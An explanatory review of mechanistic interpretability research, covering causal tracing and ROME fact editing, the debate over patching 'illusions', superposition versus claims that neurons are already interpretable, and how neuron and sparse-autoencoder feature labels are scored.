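### Causal tracing

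Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that runs the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

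The effect of the activation is

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run).

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the places where the fact returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues then separately restored the contributions of attention and of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. At the subject's last token, the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

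Restoring an activation in the residual stream shows that it carries the information but not which layer's weights supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but it still did when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. They proposed that the model's middle MLP layers look up a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

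### ROME, an editor built on the hypothesis

To test this, Meng and colleagues designed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key k, standing for the subject, into a value v, standing for what the model knows about it, so that Wk = v. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\* by averaging the layer's internal activations at the end of "Space Needle" over many short texts.
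2. Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing its idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is.
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other outputs as little as possible.

If other keys vary equally in every direction, the third step is

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*).

The change doesn't affect the output for inputs perpendicular to k\*, but it partly applies to any input that overlaps with k\*. ROME uses a version of this formula that accounts for how keys vary in ordinary text.

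Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was the more probable one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on rephrased prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

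Edits also generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly the location tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". They reported as a limitation that editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing the fact in both directions takes two edits.

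### Editing works where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They used 652 factual statements that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Edits to GPT-J usually change layers 4 to 9, but for many of the facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20.

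At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues measured success by how far an edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. They then calculated how much of the variation in success they could explain:

| Information used | Variation explained |
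|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

There wasn't much variation to explain within most layers, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This also makes a successful edit poor evidence of storage. An edit at layer 6 was almost certain to work whether or not tracing placed the fact there, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with rephrased prompts, a second data set, GPT-2 XL and another way of locating facts.

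Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to give tracing a better chance. In the version closest to tracing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing effects then explained about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone, still very little. They concluded that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. Tracing finds where information about a fact travels while the model reads a prompt, but an edit at another layer can override that information.

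Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with a broader behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by steering those heads. Steering random heads in the same way worked much less well, which seemed to show that the 16 were special. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one, so the earlier comparison had confused the choice of heads with the quality of the edit. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each worked about as well as fine-tuning the model, though none of the five had stood out in the probing.

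### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered an explanation of how an intervention can work at a place that normally does nothing. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. In the simplest case, it changes the activation along one direction v of length 1:

patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a)v,

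where a is the activation on the current input and a′ is the activation on another input.

Their example is a tiny network whose output equals its input. For an input x, its three hidden neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The neuron h₁ carries the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because its activation is always 0. Only h₃ does any work. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in activations from a run with an input of 5:

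| Direction of the patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Midway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch looks as successful as patching h₃. The value of h₁ differs between the two inputs, and the patch moves part of that difference onto h₂, which then changes the output. No input to the network can produce the activations (3, 2, 1).

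Editing the weights can work the same way. If we change h₁'s output weight from 0 to 4, the network outputs 5 for an input of 1, even though h₁ contributed nothing to the output before the edit.

This can happen in real MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each one computes 3,072 activations and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues chose an MLP layer that contributes little to the name-completion task and searched it for a direction that signals the position of the repeated name. Patching along the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the difference. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with a reduction of 140.7%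 before the removal and 127.5% after. They also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random ones, so such directions can exist without the layer's learned weights.

Makelov and colleagues then found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. ROME works in much the same way. Its change to W responds to one direction in the layer's activations and writes another into the output. The first must identify the subject and the second must be able to change the answer, but the layer doesn't need to have stored the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits with an intervention along a single direction. This explains why ROME works in so many layers. They see nothing wrong with an edit that opens a new pathway, but its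 success doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. Some of them had developed the search method that found the directions.

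Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, even h₃ has a disconnected part, because adding (0, −1, 2) to the activations leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part from the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that without rescaling it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. Either way, the test fails to separate the two directions in this network.

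Makelov and colleagues had already accepted that the labels are arbitrary in the tiny network, because rotating its coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the real one. Their argument relies on real transformers, where attention heads and MLP layers are separate parts that seem to have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments on real models. The direction in the MLP layer changed GPT-2 small's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so a direction might only reproduce the answer it was fitted to. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as the model's own representation of a landmark's location. It is a weaker defense of the inference that a fact is stored where it can be edited, because ROME also fits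 each edit to a single fact. The two sides disagree about what to call these directions, but neither gives a reason to think that a successful patch alone shows where a model stores a fact.

### How clean are the edits?

Editing methods have multiplied since 2022. One of them, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. Researchers have also developed harder tests, such as RippleEdits, which checks the consequences of an edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of the musician Prince, who founded Paisley Park Records. If someone edits the name of Prince's sibling, the model should also give the new name when asked who the sibling of Paisley Park Records' founder is.

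*SUIT* (2025) reports results for three methods, including MEMIT, on 100 edits about well-known subjects. All three scored zero on questions like the one about the record label. They scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on other logical consequences, and between 0.22 and 0.60 on preserving the subject's other relations. A model that had replaced one stored fact with another, and used the new fact as it had used the old one, should have scored much higher.

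Even the direct effect of an edit is weaker than the usual scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), ROME's success on a set of questions fell from 95.5% under the standard evaluation to 58.5% under one closer to real use. Edits can also change facts that seem unrelated to the subject, which *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes to similar internal representations. This is expected from ROME's formula, because any key that overlaps with k\* receives part of the change.

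*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) studied how edits change the computation inside Gemma-2-2B. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the paper's diagrams of the edited model's computation seemed to have appeared because of the edit. Friedman and Song then compared these changes with those on prompts about similar subjects, which the edit was not supposed to affect. Only 14.0% of the features had changed by more than this baseline.

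The old fact may also survive an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT work by making the model attend too strongly to the edited subject, which suppresses the original answer. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits also recovered the original answers for other edited facts, which is hard to explain if each edit had overwritten its fact. But undoing an edit does not always restore the original answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model that was edited to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris" and, after further training, answered "London".

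### Do the middle layers store facts?

The tracing result itself has held up well. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated it in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers recovered the facts. Edits to the two masked models also worked best at that token and in a similar range of layers. The best layers for editing did not exactly match those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring the results of edits directly.

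Other researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models, and places recall in layers 2 to 8 of Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of a model that handles images and text. The basic success rate was 95.2% with tracing and 94.8% with the last three layers. Tracing raised the score on a finer test of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the score on a finer test of side effects from 19.8 to 17.4.

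MLP layers can store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructs MLP layers that store facts very efficiently inside a transformer, and changes the facts by swapping one layer for another. In Craver's terms, this is a how-possibly model of fact storage, not a how-actually one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that researchers can also install new behaviour in attention, though less easily, and describes MLP layers as a reasonable default for editing rather than a necessary one. A fact may also not have a single location in a model, since *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found several separate paths that could each retrieve the same fact.

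The storage claim is therefore plausible as a claim about where models do much of their fact recall, but nobody has shown that a particular fact is stored in a particular layer. A better test would use tracing to predict which facts a model will lose and which it will keep when someone ablates part of one MLP layer. An ablation can only remove what the layer contributes, whereas an edit can add the answer almost anywhere. Backup pathways could still hide the loss, so the test would have to ablate those too.

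## Superposition: why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many neurons in the MLP layers where Meng and colleagues looked for facts seem to respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes those layers much harder to explain. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses the same neuron to introduce the problem to general readers. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that this explanation was wrong, even for the cat-and-car neuron.

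Superposition is only one possible explanation for observed polysemanticity, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A layer with two neurons could represent two features along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons' axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features without superposition, because the layer has enough dimensions to keep them perpendicular.

### Five features in two dimensions

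A layer with two neurons has only two dimensions, so at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other. It can still represent five features if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Each feature has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 with each of the other two.

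Call the features A to E, in order round the pentagon. If the input contains A, the layer's activation points along A's direction, and the network reads each feature by measuring how far the activation overlaps with that feature's direction. It can then clean up the readings by subtracting 0.31 and turning negative results into zero, as a ReLU does:

| Features present | Readings for A, B, C, D, E | After the clean-up |
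|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The network detects A correctly, though a little weakly, when A occurs alone. But when A and C occur together, it misses both and falsely detects B. So the arrangement is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present in half of them.

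The neurons in this layer look polysemantic. If one neuron's axis runs through A, its activations for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. The overlaps can be much smaller in larger layers. In 1,000 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, which leaves room for far more than 1,000 features, though the interference adds up when many are active together.

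### From toy models to real networks

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to squeeze artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x lists the features in the input, h is the compressed version, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. The weights W give each feature a direction, and b is the adjustment that was −0.31 in the pentagon. When features were often present, the networks gave the most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, and their directions formed regular shapes, including the pentagon, without anyone building those shapes in.

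The experiments showed that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it real networks contain, because Elhage and colleagues chose the features and how often they occurred. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with its number of neurons. Researchers later probed language models and found some neurons dedicated to one feature, and some groups of polysemantic neurons that identified a feature only in combination.

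Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them, and the evidence that networks do it is weaker. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* built a network by hand that used superposition to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames. A network trained on the same task used this mechanism only in part, and some of its neurons followed a strategy without superposition. Another toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with just 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that its advantage came from accidentally mixing the inputs together in the training targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

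### Neurons that branch out

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most polysemanticity to ordinary, largely fixable problems with networks and the tools for studying them. Cammarata attributes most of the rest to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones during training. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its responses were unrelated. Cammarata presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis.

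Under a new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the old method of computing a neuron's ideal image tended to add whiskers and fur, because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the computed images closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes its activation most negative. Fox faces, flames and the jets from a fireboat activated it, while round shapes had the opposite effect.

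Cammarata and Olah had also found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field in 2020. A car detector appeared to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The new analysis, which included ablations, reportedly found that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, and that the car signal passes through them to the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the superposition interpretation requires.

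The most direct test was to retrain InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99 to 100% were easy to interpret after retraining at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that later designers introduced to help deep layers learn. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them, these changes should not have fixed the problem. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In a harsher test that 高 describes, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. One of the ten responded to curves and rings that had previously been split among ten separate detectors.

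These are real interventions, and they make superposition a poor explanation of InceptionV1's last layer. But "easily interpretable" is a judgement made by the person who proposed the theory, and the result may not hold for other image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that newer designs are cleaner than AlexNet. Someone could check this by repeating the comparison on the retrained InceptionV1.

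### What each account rules out

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network can combine features in many almost equally good ways, so the combinations should look arbitrary and change from one training run to the next. The network should keep features that often occur together on separate neurons, because they would interfere with each other. Under recursive generalization, every new response a neuron acquires should be connected to its earlier ones, and things that occur together are likely to share a neuron. 高 gives the example of a neuron that responded to rapeseed flowers and then came to respond to dogs in flower fields as well. Under superposition, that pairing would be unlikely if the network needed to tell the flowers from the dogs.

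Whether a neuron's responses seem connected depends largely on what counts as a connection, because almost any two things have some property in common. The flower neuron's responses also spread to yellow things, round things and eventually broccoli. Suppose people would call a random pair of concepts related 20% of the time. If a neuron already responds to five things, and a new one needs to be related to only one of them, an arbitrary new response would count as connected about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵, treating the comparisons as independent). The V-shape reading also has to explain the cat legs in the original description. A cat's legs may make a V, but a critic could fairly object that this explanation came afterwards.

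Researchers can avoid this problem by stating the theory's predictions in advance. "This neuron detects V shapes" predicts that the neuron will respond to a V made of matchsticks and respond less to a car with a rounded front. "This neuron grew from 'iy' to 'diy' to 'do it yourself'" predicts the order in which the responses appear in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. Researchers could also use a null model, mixing responses from different neurons at random and asking people to find a chain that connects each set, without telling them which sets are real. If people succeed about as often with the random sets as with the real ones, the chains are redescriptions.

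Cammarata's figures for language models have the same weakness. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two can have different roles.) Cammarata reasonably cautions that the exact figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The 90% figure therefore tests the theory only if someone defines "one job" beforehand.

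### Scoring a description by its predictions

A description of a neuron becomes testable when someone uses it to predict the neuron's activations. In 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, with the activation marked at each token, and wrote a short description.
2. Given only this description and a passage, a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
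3. The score measured how closely the predicted activations matched the real ones. It was 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the description was no help.

Cammarata reports that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used. A neuron with a low score may still have a simple role, because the model may have written a poor description or simulated the neuron badly from a good one.

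A high score can also mislead because it depends on the text used for testing. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, and other directions, in BERT. The top sentences from one collection of text often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron could seem to have a different theme in another collection. Each collection contains only part of what activates a neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to lists of people would seem to respond to athletes in sports reports and to actors in film reviews. Each description would predict the neuron's activity well on new sentences from its own collection but fail on the other.

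### Predicting modern neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Cammarata's view more formally in November. Cammarata is a co-author, and all five authors work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They listed three ways in which their claim could have failed:

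- Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of neurons or other directions made sense.
- Each neuron might respond strongly to such a wide mixture of inputs that no short description covered them.
- Descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

To test the first possibility, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the experts' effect comes from a small share of strong activations. To test the second, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

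The predictive tests used descriptions that AI agents had written after experimenting on the neurons. With a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is easy to rule out, so high accuracy doesn't show that a description is precise. If a neuron fires only for the *Titanic*, the description "ships" will do almost as well as the right one, since few random passages mention ships. Passages about other ships would be a harder and more useful comparison.

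The next test had a causal element. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could recover 0.008 of that, the simulated activations would recover about 0.006. The description "ships" would do badly on this test because it would activate the *Titanic* neuron in the wrong places. But the 73% applies to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say their descriptions are less precise for weaker ones.

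They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the most impressive of the three results, because a description that merely summarised the collection's strongest examples would give no reason to expect that new text could beat them all. The result also partly addresses the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, since the new text didn't come from the collection. However, other kinds of text might still activate the same neuron for a different reason.

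Success with neurons doesn't show that neurons are special. Any weighted mixture of neurons defines a direction in activation space, and there are infinitely many of these. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the neat groups would reflect the text or the clustering method more than the neurons. The prediction scores should also be compared with scores for random directions, because a capable agent might write a useful description of an arbitrary direction too.

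testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents the results came from, and suggests harder ones. They include gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These matter for safety because unfamiliar inputs are where people most need to know what a model will do. A simple standard, which the same post proposes, is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

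### What a neuron writes

Most of this work is about what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead examines what a neuron contributes to the output. A neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely for two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the author of the fourth Gospel and those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

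Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The 1% figure supports the view that neurons are easier to understand than they look, but it only covers concepts contributed at the same moment. A neuron's output could still serve one purpose in some contexts and an unrelated purpose in others.

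Neurons have also done fairly well in direct comparisons with trained tools. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering directions, though successful steering doesn't show that neurons are the units the network uses.

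### More neurons in larger models

The figure of 92.2% came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the study measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. These are the results for dense models, which have no separate experts:

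| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, if the count includes the "shared expert", which processes every token and which they left intact. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when inneratom-ai tested them only on the tokens that the router had sent them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens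 instead, which means that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on which token it is handling.

The study's title claims more than its results support. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one token, so a complete explanation gets harder as models grow. But each neuron could still have one clear function. The results count against the idea that large models become simple, but they don't show whether those models' neurons respond to unrelated things.

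### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if each neuron responded to only one thing, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a transformer that is using nearly all its capacity, partly because the residual stream has much more to compress. In GPT-2 small, the 12 MLP layers have 48 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so the neurons' outputs can't all be perpendicular to one another.

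Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. As evidence, Linsefors cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the layers were computing many more features than they had neurons, one might expect more components, although the method could have missed some. The proposal would explain why neurons can look fairly clean while the residual stream does not. It also predicts that an MLP layer won't compute more independent features than it has neurons, so a clear case of one doing so would count against it.

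Superposition in the residual stream still assumes that features are directions. If a direction always stood for one feature, changing its strength should change only how strongly that feature is present. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered a model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. However, Hewitt optimised these vectors to have such effects, and an optimised intervention can produce activations that no ordinary input would, as the work on editing facts showed. The experiments therefore show that a model can respond to a direction in complicated ways, but not that it normally represents its features like this.

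### The dispute over how much this explains

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions online, but several researchers thought it claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. At the Alignment Research Center, Jacob Hilton put the share of the best models' internal processes that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also objected that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

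Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because we can know what makes each neuron fire without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. Potts's objection was fairer in October than it is now, because Tigges and colleagues have since tested descriptions against neurons' behaviour.

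Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and Latent Space describes the Japanese company Rakuten using its work in production. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Goodfire therefore has a commercial reason to want neurons to be readable, which makes tests by outsiders more valuable. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure by having neurons relabelled. The study would be most informative if the labellers also received random directions and didn't know which were which.

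## Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

If networks store features in superposition, researchers need a way to separate features that share the same neurons. Their main tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. A language model labels each direction with a phrase such as "legal terms". Many labels predict well which text will activate a feature. But labels for features from untrained networks often predict about as well, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

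### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation, such as the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B at one token. The autoencoder encodes it as a list of feature strengths z, then uses z to build a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f, often a ReLU, sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

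loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features. If λ is 0.1, using a feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the second term, so this lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the k strongest features. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features and uses about 160 for each token.

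Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the sparse autoencoder's loss rewards features that people can understand. Researchers add the labels afterwards by having a language model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a short description, much as they do for neurons. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two ways to score these labels with little compute. In "detection", a judge model sees the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

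The label "legal terms" is more than a redescription, because it predicts that the feature won't respond to recipes. But it only predicts which text activates the feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues also proposed scoring by intervention, which means strengthening a feature and checking whether its label fits the change in the model's output. This comes closer to testing the feature's role, although strengthening a feature can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use it.

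In an early comparison from 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues found that labels for sparse autoencoder features scored higher than labels for neurons, random directions and principal components. So a language model's ability to find a theme in anything can't fully explain the high scores. But the features and baselines all came from the same trained networks, so the comparison couldn't show how much the scores depended on what the networks had learned.

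### Features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, supplied that null model. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of them:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
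- the same as the second version, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

As a control, they gave the trained model random numbers in place of each token's embedding, and drew new ones every time the token appeared.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The gap in label scores between them was wider in the smallest models. This fits a 2023 Anthropic study, in which label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

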